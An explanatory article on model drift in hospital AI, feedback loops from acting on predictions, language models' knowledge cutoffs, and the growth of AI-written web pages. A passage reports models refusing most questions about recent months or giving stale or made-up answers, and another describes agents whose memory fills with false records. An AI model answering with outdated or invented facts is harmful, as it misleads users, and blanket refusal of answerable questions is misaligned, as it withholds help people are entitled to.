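A model keeps what it learned from its training data until someone retrains it. Meanwhile, a hospital that uses it gets new patients, scanners and diseases. As the mismatch with the training data grows, the model may make more mistakes, or its error rate may stay the same while its warnings become less useful.

### Three forms of drift

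Researchers classify drift by which part of the relation between inputs X and outcomes Y changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives compact definitions of the three forms:

- In covariate shift, or "virtual" drift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) doesn't, as when the hospital starts to see many more elderly patients.
- In label shift, the frequency of outcomes P(Y) changes, but P(X|Y) stays the same. Pneumonia becomes less common after the winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray.
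- In concept drift, or "real" drift, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) doesn't, as when doctors start treating smaller nodules as suspicious.

These forms rarely occur alone, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) note in *Drift Happens*. Label shift also changes what an image implies, because a faint shadow is less likely to be pneumonia when pneumonia is rare.

### Why alarms get worse when a disease gets rarer

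Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease that it leaves alone. *ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, gives the example of a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If a share p of patients have a clot, the share of alarms that are correct is

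0.94p / (0.94p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The guide works this out for 3% of patients. The table extends it to other frequencies, per 10,000 scans.

| Patients with a clot | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Missed clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 940 | 450 | 68% | 60 |
| 3% | 282 | 485 | 37% | 18 |
| 1% | 94 | 495 | 16% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% | 0.6 |

The program is the same in every row, and its overall accuracy is always about 95%. But when 3% of patients have a clot, about one alarm in three is correct, and when 0.1% do, only about one in 54 is. If clots become more common, a larger share of alarms are correct, but the program misses more patients who have clots.

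Label shift is the easiest form to correct. If the hospital knows the disease's new frequency, it can multiply the odds that an alarm is correct by the new odds of the disease and divide by the old odds. When the frequency falls from 3% to 1%, this lowers the probability that an alarm is correct from 37% to the correct figure of 16%, without retraining. Concept drift has no such shortcut, because someone has to label new cases.

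Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. The US Veterans Health Administration uses this algorithm to flag the tenth of patients most likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. When the researchers applied its original settings to 27.8 million observations, it caught about 48% of the patients who were hospitalised or died in both 2016 and 2020, and its false-positive rate rose only from 8.5% to 8.8%. But these outcomes became less common, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, and the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The change in frequency alone would have lowered that share to about 15%. Performance did not drift significantly between 2016 and 2018, and the decline came around the start of the pandemic.

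### Do deployed models always get worse?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) was an early attempt to measure ageing across many models. The researchers trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, then tested them at random later dates. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had avoided datasets with abrupt changes. That figure doesn't measure how large the declines were. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed badly, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

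Holzinger and Colletti found that the models that fit their own period best often lose the most accuracy on later data. They trained networks to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The best networks scored about 93% on the period their training covered and 79% on later years. A much simpler network fell only from 69% to 62%. The better networks were still far more accurate on average, so a small decline isn't enough reason to choose a model. In sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about 3 points out of 98.

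Clinical systems can go wrong in ways that the usual score doesn't show. That score, AUROC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. It says nothing about whether a predicted risk of 20% really means 20%, which is a matter of calibration. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months:

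| System | AUROC before use | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope before use | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from lab tests | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

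In the first two systems, calibration worsened while the ranking score barely changed. The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patients. Some of it may also reflect the move from a clean test set to live use, rather than the passing of time.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but its forecast of the beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, out of roughly 62 daily admissions.

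A model can also score worse because the new cases are harder for any model. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures can't distinguish this from a failure to keep up. One way to distinguish them is to test an old model and a newly trained one on the same recent cases. When Williams and colleagues retrained their model every six months, the bed error averaged 4.0, so stale data explained a little under half of the original error. Even with retraining, the error grew over the years.

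The same kind of comparison in Hong Kong showed that older models performed only slightly worse. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compared models that were each trained on one year of patient data and tested on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* likewise reports only a modest decline for a model that predicts deaths after surgery.

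At the other extreme, a model of drug-resistant infections saw its score fall from 0.924 to 0.586 in its first new year, according to *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*. The share of resistant cases had halved. But the new test included only 60 patients, so the score was uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 0.70. Models often decay, but these results don't support a standard rate of decay or a fixed useful lifetime.

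### What do language models know about recent events?

A language model's training data stop at a cutoff date. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out on June 9, 2026 with data up to January, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for its current models, so in December those models will have no information about the autumn unless they look it up.

A model's knowledge can also become sparse well before its cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench* from 1,713 questions about news events, about 30 for each month. They score answers from 0 to 2 and look for sudden drops in the scores over time. The table shows their leaderboard results for two models from late 2025. The stated cutoffs are January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* confirms the Claude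 date.

| Month of the event | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| December 2024 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| January 2025 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| February 2025 | 0.62 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 0.21 | 0 |
| June 2025 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 therefore had little information about the last five or six months before its stated cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so a dataset collected in August contains far less about July than a later one would. A low score can also mean that the model declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about the period after December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% of those about the period after its own score dropped in September 2023, and most of the answers it gave were wrong.

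An outdated answer can be harder to spot than an invented one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates "stale recall", in which a model gives an answer that used to be right, from confabulation, in which it makes one up. Among six small open models, the one with the earliest cutoff did both most often. Pęzik and colleagues give an example of stale recall. They asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. Its answer relied on older, looser American standards and did not mention that the European Union had set a limit at exactly that level in February 2024.

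Web search makes up for much of a model's outdated knowledge when news is widely reported. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots that could search the web on 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reports. The best chatbots got over 90% right when they could choose from a list of answers, but scored 11–13% lower when they had to write their own.

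Models have more trouble with obscure facts. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that depend on little-known facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, models scored 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same type that took people about as much effort. Part of the models' success on BrowseComp had come from memory, since they could answer up to 44.5% of its questions without any tools and often used search to confirm a guess. When the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer, the average score fell to 6%, while the same models averaged 26% without search. When a search did return the right evidence, the models used it less than a third of the time. These models were from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may search better. Search also can't help if nobody has published the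 fact, or if the pages it finds are AI-written and wrong.

### Why the decline is hard to see

Drift harms a model's performance most on cases with few examples in its training data. The hospital's model was trained on 100 reports of the rare tumour, so if a new scanner changes how the tumour looks, those reports offer little help in recognising it. The training data includes no reports of a disease that appeared last month. Language models have the same problem with obscure facts, because few documents mention them.

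The hospital also gets less evidence that something is wrong. It sees 10,000 patients a year, and about ten of them have the tumour. If drift raises the share of these cases that the model misses from 10% to 30%, the expected number of misses rises from one to three a year. But even if the miss rate stayed at 10%, the model would miss three or more cases in 7% of years, so a single year with three misses is only weak evidence of drift.

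Outcomes also arrive late. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the hospital learned the true outcome after one to three days for sudden deterioration, but only after two to eight weeks for diagnoses from lab tests. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months, which can't be fully scored until six months have passed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan (2025) of American Express, describes the same delay in industry. Some labels never arrive, because a patient whom the model wrongly clears may get no further tests.

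### Alarms on the inputs

Developers can check inputs without waiting for outcomes. Kopanitsa found that missing and delayed data gave early warning of worse calibration. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* found that the main change in the inputs in intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019 came at about the same time as a change in model performance.

But many changes are harmless. Vela and colleagues saw models stay accurate through visible shifts in their data, and they warn against retraining because of such shifts alone. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) look instead for disagreement between models. If several models fit the old data equally well but make different predictions for new patients, the old data are probably no longer enough to determine the right prediction. This method should produce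 fewer false alarms, but it can't detect pure concept drift, because the models may all make the same outdated prediction.

The population stability index, a common alarm, sorts an input such as age into bins, compares the old share e of patients in each bin with the new share a, and adds up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over the bins. Many companies treat 0.2 as the alarm level. With ten equally full bins and n new patients, chance alone produces an index of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50.

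Singh (2026) tested the index in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, using 30 simulated days of census data with 14 inputs and no drift. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 people per day, 29 days with 100, about 12 with 150, and fewer than two with 200. Other methods had far fewer false alarms in small batches, but one of them missed nearly every shift that Singh introduced.

Even in huge batches, the index can miss a change in how common a rare case is. If the hospital tracks the share of patients with the tumour and it rises from 0.1% to 1%, the index is only about 0.02, a tenth of the alarm level. The hospital therefore needs a separate count and a separate error rate for the tumour.

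### When to retrain, and on what

Retraining on a fixed schedule is simple and catches gradual change. Retraining after an alarm can respond sooner to a sudden change, but it depends on the alarm being right. Both need recent cases with confirmed outcomes, and the model may already have affected those outcomes by influencing treatment. More frequent retraining isn't always better; in the Australian emergency department, retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six. Williams and colleagues didn't test longer gaps or retraining triggered by alarms.

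Which data a model is retrained on may matter more than when it is retrained. Williams and colleagues retrained on everything collected so far, and note that this can hide a recent change. Suppose the hospital has 100,000 old reports and adds 5,000 every six months. A new disease appears in one in 50 of the new reports. After the first update, it makes up only about one in 1,000 of the training reports, so the model treats it as being as rare as the tumour. Training on only the latest 5,000 reports would fix that, but would leave the model with about five examples of the tumour instead of 105. Data from a short period can also miss a season. In one of Vela and colleagues' weather tests, a network trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

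An update can also erase skills the model already had. Pęzik and colleagues cite this risk as one reason developers seldom make major updates to large language models. Keeping old cases in the training mix reduces the risk, and a fixed test can catch some of the forgetting that still occurs. *AEGIS*, a system for approving updates to medical AI, tests every new version on the same patients. In its sepsis trial, it used 4,067 patients and was set to reject any version that caught fewer than 65% of sepsis cases.

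A random set of that size would contain only about four patients with the hospital's tumour, so the hospital would have to add more on purpose. A fixed set also goes out of date, and it can't show whether the model recognises a disease that appeared after the set was made. The hospital needs a second test made of newly confirmed cases, and it has to keep replacing them with newer ones.

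## What happens when a system shapes the data it learns from?

A newly confirmed case is a fair test of a model only if the model did not affect its outcome. Once a hospital acts on a model's warnings, its records describe patients whose care the model influenced. Training the next model on those records can make it worse, even though the data are fresh, accurate and about real people.

### How a useful warning disappears

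Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients each year share a pattern of test results, and 40% of them would suddenly deteriorate under ordinary care. The hospital's model learned this from old records and flags all 1,000. Doctors give every flagged patient an early treatment that cuts the rate to 10%, which prevents 300 emergencies a year.

A year later, the hospital retrains the model on the latest records, in which only 10% of these patients deteriorated. If the new model flags only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, it won't flag this group. None of them get the early treatment, and 400 deteriorate. The next update restores the warning, and the cycle repeats.

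Keeping the old records makes the failures less frequent but doesn't stop them. The group's average rate falls to 25% after one treated year and to 20% after two, and then the warning disappears. In the long run, the group goes untreated one year in three instead of every other year. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on these loops, lists both problems: models that underestimate risk after successful treatment, and models that oscillate under continuous retraining.

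*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose predictions prompt effective treatment as a victim of its own success. If the model predicts that 40% of patients will have an outcome and treatment reduces that to 10%, the model looks inaccurate even before anyone retrains it. The models that prompt the most effective treatments can therefore appear the least accurate.

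The loop can also run the other way. In an invented example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from anyone below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. These patients were already rare, and now the records contain none who received ECMO, so the hospital wouldn't find out if the machines improved enough to save them.

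False alarms can also reinforce themselves if doctors trust a model so much that they record its mistakes as real diagnoses. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work in which this over-reliance raised the false-positive rate of models that later trained on the same cases.

### Evidence from simulations and real use

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated these loops with 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two American health systems. They varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the treatments worked. They set each model to catch 90% of cases, so any damage to a model would lower its specificity, meaning more false alarms.

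In one study, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. When the researchers built the death model after a kidney-injury model had been in use, it lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, so one model can spoil the data for another. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers found no updating method that worked everywhere, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when doctors use a model. An editorial published with the study compared the decline to the collapse of language models trained on their own output, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

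A simulation can't establish how large the effect is in real hospitals, and Scotland's experience shows why it is hard to measure. Each month, the country's health service calculates a score, called SPARRA, that estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency admission in the next year. Family doctors have been able to see scores from the third version since 2012/13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third version's scores (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

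The new version looked better because, among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more had an emergency admission than among the old version's top 50,000. But if a doctor saw a high score from the old version and prevented an admission, that score would look like a false alarm in the records. The new version, trained on those records, would learn that the patient was at low risk. Some patients could then lose their warning when the new version replaces the old one. Admission records alone can't show how many patients this affects.

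*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes the same problem with EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score. A new score fitted directly to patient records would estimate the risk remaining after a doctor has seen the existing score and perhaps acted on it.

### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of these loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Using a model with settings θ produces data with distribution D(θ). If the current model has settings θ_t, retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

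Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the settings change slightly, γ is the least the error function curves, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. For squared error on a single predicted risk, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1.

The hospital's 20% cut-off breaks this condition, because a tiny change in the prediction can move the actual risk from 10% to 40%. Suppose doctors instead increase treatment steadily with predicted risk, so that each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by 0.75 points, making ε 0.75. The predictions then go from 40% to 10%, 32.5%, 15.6% and 28.3%, and settle at about 23%.

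A stable prediction can still mislead. The 23% is the risk for patients whose doctors have seen a prediction of 23% and acted on it. A doctor who mistook it for the risk under ordinary care would be wrong by 17 percentage points. The ECMO model is also stable once it predicts 0% survival, because nobody in the group then gets the machine, so everyone dies and retraining produces the same prediction.

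A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible error. In an example based on Perdomo and colleagues' formula, an outcome normally occurs in 70% of one group and 30% of another, and predictions push the rates further apart. The stable model predicts 75% and 25%, and those are the rates that then occur. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83% and 17%, although the true rates are then 77% and 23%. Its error is lower because its exaggerated predictions push the rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

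The 2020 theorem covers only models with limited influence on their data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong. Suppose a video's quality earns it 2 minutes of viewing, and each predicted minute adds another 1.5 because the platform displays the video more prominently. With each retraining, a prediction of 10 minutes grows to 17, then 27.5, and keeps growing. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which divides each update by a constant. If the constant is 4, the predictions fall from 10 to 4.25, 2.1 and 1.3, and settle at 0.8. A video of half the quality settles at 0.4, so the model still ranks the two videos correctly, although it predicts the wrong number of minutes for each.

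The ranking can go wrong if prominence helps some videos more than others. For example, without a penalty, a video with 2 minutes of quality and a boost of 0.2 per predicted minute settles at 2.5 minutes, while one with 1.5 minutes of quality and a boost of 0.5 settles at 3. Hardt's proof also assumes that every kind of video stays in the data, which is false if a platform stops showing some kinds.

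### Cases that never enter the record

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it serves 50 small groups, such as people in unusual occupations, and 5% of borrowers in each would default. It makes ten loans to each group, then refuses any group in which more than 10% defaulted. A group has a 9% chance of at least two defaults in ten loans, so the lender shuts out about four of the 50 through bad luck.

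The lender makes no more loans to those four groups, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its mistake. If a risky group happens to look safe, the lender keeps lending and soon sees the defaults. Mistaken refusals therefore last much longer than mistaken approvals. The refusals also fall mostly on small groups, because a large group with 1,000 past loans would almost never look twice as risky as it is.

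A recommender system has the same problem, because it collects reactions only to what it shows. If 1% of viewers would love an unusual video and the system shows it to 20 people, there is an 82% chance that none of them will love it. If the system then sets the video's appeal to zero, it will never show the video again. Zero is then an absorbing state, as it was for the tumour under perfect copying, even though the video and its potential fans still exist.

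### What it costs to get the evidence back

The lender could approve some refused applicants at random, which is a form of exploration. Suppose it refuses 20,000 people a year and lends to 1% of them anyway. If 30% of those 200 borrowers default at a loss of $5,000 each, and the others bring in $1,000 each, the experiment costs $160,000 a year. A group with 100 applicants a year would get only about one of these loans, so it would take the lender about 20 years to make 20 of them.

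The lender would do better to make 20 loans to each group it has excluded. On average, it would earn $14,000 from the loans to a safe group and lose $16,000 on the loans to a group with a 30% default rate. After the 20 loans, a safe group that had been unlucky would have a 68% chance of getting its overall default rate back to 10% or less. A recommender could likewise reserve some slots for videos it has little data on, although it would then show people more things they don't like.

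*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes holding out a group of patients whose doctors don't use a medical score, to show what happens under ordinary care. The group must be large enough to give reliable estimates without denying too many people the benefit of the score. The paper gives methods for finding the best size and demonstrates them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

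The table shows this trade-off for the hospital's 1,000 high-risk patients. Each held-out patient has a 40% risk instead of 10%. If 20% or fewer of the held-out patients deteriorate, the hospital wrongly drops the warning for everyone, which causes 300 more emergencies the next year.

| Patients held out | Extra emergencies among them | Chance of wrongly dropping the warning | Expected extra emergencies in total |
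|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 17% | 53 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 3% | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.2% | 16 |
| 100 | 30 | under 0.01% | 30 |

A held-out group of 25 to 50 patients is best here, but it still harms identifiable patients to benefit later ones. Rare diseases make the choice harder. The hospital sees about ten patients a year with the tumour, so to reach 25 it would have to withhold the model's help from all of them for two and a half years.

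Balcarcel and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Hospitals could randomly assign whole units to use a model or not, but such trials are expensive, can take years and are sometimes unethical. Hospitals could also build models that predict each patient's outcome under a particular treatment. Ordinary records are enough for this only if researchers can account for why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. If every flagged patient gets it, researchers have no untreated flagged patients to compare them with.

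### Search results that fill up with AI-written pages

A system can also start taking in model output without being retrained. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. New pages can change its answers even though the model itself stays the same.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested this in February 2026 with 1,000 search questions. They collected ten web pages for each question, then had a small language model combine them into new articles designed to rank well in searches. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds. Two search methods chose the ten best pages, one by matching words and the other with a language model.

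| Synthetic share of all pages | Synthetic share of top ten, word matching | Synthetic share of top ten, language model | Correct answers, word matching | Correct answers, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Synthetic pages took over the search results while accuracy barely moved. The new articles were correct more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%), so a user might see this as an improvement. But all 20 articles drew on the same ten pages, so they added no independent evidence. Yu and colleagues didn't measure whether details found on only one original page survived. They also didn't make new articles from earlier synthetic ones, so the experiment shows how model output gets into search results but not what happens after many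 rounds of copying.

In a second test, the added articles contained deliberate errors. When these articles made up two thirds of the pages, they still filled 19% of the top ten places under word matching, while the language model ranked almost none of them in the top ten.

### Answers based on a model's own articles

In *RAG Collapse* (August 2026), Druck and Smith fed a model's answers back into the sources it used. The model first answered a question ten times using real web pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which became sources for the next round. In one version, the articles replaced all the sources at once. In another, they replaced one source per round. In the third and most realistic version, the researchers added the articles to a searchable collection that also held the original pages.

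For questions such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", the researchers counted the ten answers as collapsed if they all named exactly the same things. For more general questions, the two answers in every pair they compared had to paraphrase each other. By the end, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) had collapsed. In the largest test of the searchable version, with 742 questions, the collapsed share rose from 7% to 74%. Answers didn't collapse in control runs without the model's own articles.

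The less often the original answers mentioned something, the more likely it was to disappear. Even things mentioned in all ten original answers dropped out about 7–10% of the time. When the question was about the best Twitch streamers, one streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared often vanished.

Chance would produce some of this, but the models also favoured their own articles, citing 38.9% of them, compared with 9.4% of other AI-written pages and 7.4% of human-written ones. Among sources that another model had rated highest for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3%. In the version that replaced one source per round, a single article by the model raised the share of restaurant-type questions that collapsed from 3% to 23%.

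These simulations probably exaggerate how fast the process happens, because in them nobody publishes anything new. Druck and Smith haven't shown that the process is happening in live systems, where search engines may filter out near-duplicates.

### Agents that read their own notes

An AI agent may save its conclusions and look them up later. Chen, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (September 2026), using one number about an invented company. The agent's memory started with ten records, nine of which gave the same wrong number. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records at random, answered a question about the company and saved its answer without deleting any earlier records.

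Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 ended with mostly true ones, and 8 fell in between, so an average would describe the results badly. In two runs of the same model, the agent began by reading eight records, seven of them false. The agent that answered correctly finished with a memory that was 7% false, while the one that repeated the error finished at 99%. A more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 of its runs.

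The researchers also tested real facts. When every record the agents read was false, the agents repeated the error 71% of the time for the facts the models had learned least well and 41% of the time for those they had learned best. A model's prior learning therefore protects obscure facts least.

Outside information helped most when it came early. In a small test, 20% of runs went wrong when the researchers inserted 15 true records at the start of the 150 steps, 33% when they spread the records out, 40% when they inserted them at the end, and 47% when they added none. A larger test ranked the four conditions in the same order, but the percentages are unreliable, since the failure rate without true records rose from 47% to 79% with more runs. A filter that favoured entries agreeing with the majority made things worse, leaving 99.3% of the memories false.

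How agents look up records also matters. When only 10% of a memory's records were false at the start, choosing records by similarity instead of at random lowered the share of runs that went wrong by 50 percentage points. Agents also gave the right answer much more often when they got eight tries with different records, because the truth was still in the memory. But in the worst runs, only one of the 160 records was true. An agent that reads eight at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and if it does, the other seven will all contradict it.

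## Is fresh human data running short, and has it harmed current models?

The effect of these loops outside simulations depends partly on how much of the web AI models have already written. Published estimates of that share range from 10% to 74%, mostly because they measure different things.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector called Open Pangram on almost half a million English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, the detector found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10%. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* gives the share as 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November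 2022.

The first figure covers all pages online, and the second only recent additions. The two are consistent if about a quarter of the sampled pages are newer than ChatGPT and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the older ones. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of all pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had generated or edited. They examined 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 crawls since 2019, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and corrected for detector errors.

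Studies of new pages find higher shares. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive by the date they were first archived, and found that about 35% of new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, puts the figure at about half in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, but counts only articles and listicles. The largest figure, 74%, comes from a 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026). Ahrefs counted new pages that "include AI content", a much looser test than being mainly AI-written.

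| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
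| Graphite | New English articles and listicles that are mainly AI-written, early 2026 | 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI content, 2025 | 74% |

Older forecasts were higher still. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### Why detectors disagree

A detector misses some AI text and flags some human text. If it catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, the true share of AI pages is

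(share flagged − f) / (s − f).

Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in tests. Correcting Pew's 10% for that rate and for 1% false alarms gives about 13%. This is still far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages with the same archive and detector. Pew's 10% and the 33% can both be right only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages in Pew's study. It does seem to have flagged pages less readily in that study, since it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 in the other study, compared with Pew's 1%. The two studies also chose and weighted pages differently, but it isn't clear whether this explains the rest of the gap.

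The stated range for the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is probably too narrow. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English pages, but their model suggests that it was hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate rests mainly on Open Pangram. In other languages, Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI text in a test that used models from around 2023. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the tests covered.

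Detectors also disagree about edited text. In 258 English texts that people wrote with a model, the model typically produced 77% of the text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts, and the second detector flagged 34%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. This matters for training because a page on which a person reports something new would count as AI text if a chatbot tidied the wording.

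### Where is AI text growing?

The studies also seem to conflict on the trend. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The AI share of the whole web can still rise when the AI share of new pages stays constant. Suppose models write half of all new pages, and new pages replace a fifth of the web each year. The AI share of the web would go from zero to 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three. Growth slows in this example, but the measured growth sped up, so AI writing or editing has probably kept spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as those of shops and local businesses.

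Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, which include Wikimedia and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central ones. The two least-connected groups had 70.5% of the pages and accounted for 78.8% of the growth. Their examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a Louisville dog-walking service.

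A developer who trains mainly on well-linked sites will therefore collect less AI-generated text. But small sites may be the only public source for a local custom or an unusual breed of rabbit, so dropping them could remove rare cases too.

### Is human text running out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024) that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a model can usefully reread the same text. Their 90% interval ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They projected that if trends continued, language models would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 5% of the central estimate.

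"Running out" here means that developers could no longer get better results by adding more old text. The text itself would still exist. Keeping a model up to date requires a flow of new text, and in some places that flow has nearly stopped. On Stack Overflow, programmers ask questions and other programmers answer them. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives the yearly totals:

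| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

At this rate, the site will get about 21,000 questions in 2026, or 1% of its 2016 total. The actual drop is probably larger, because the totals exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

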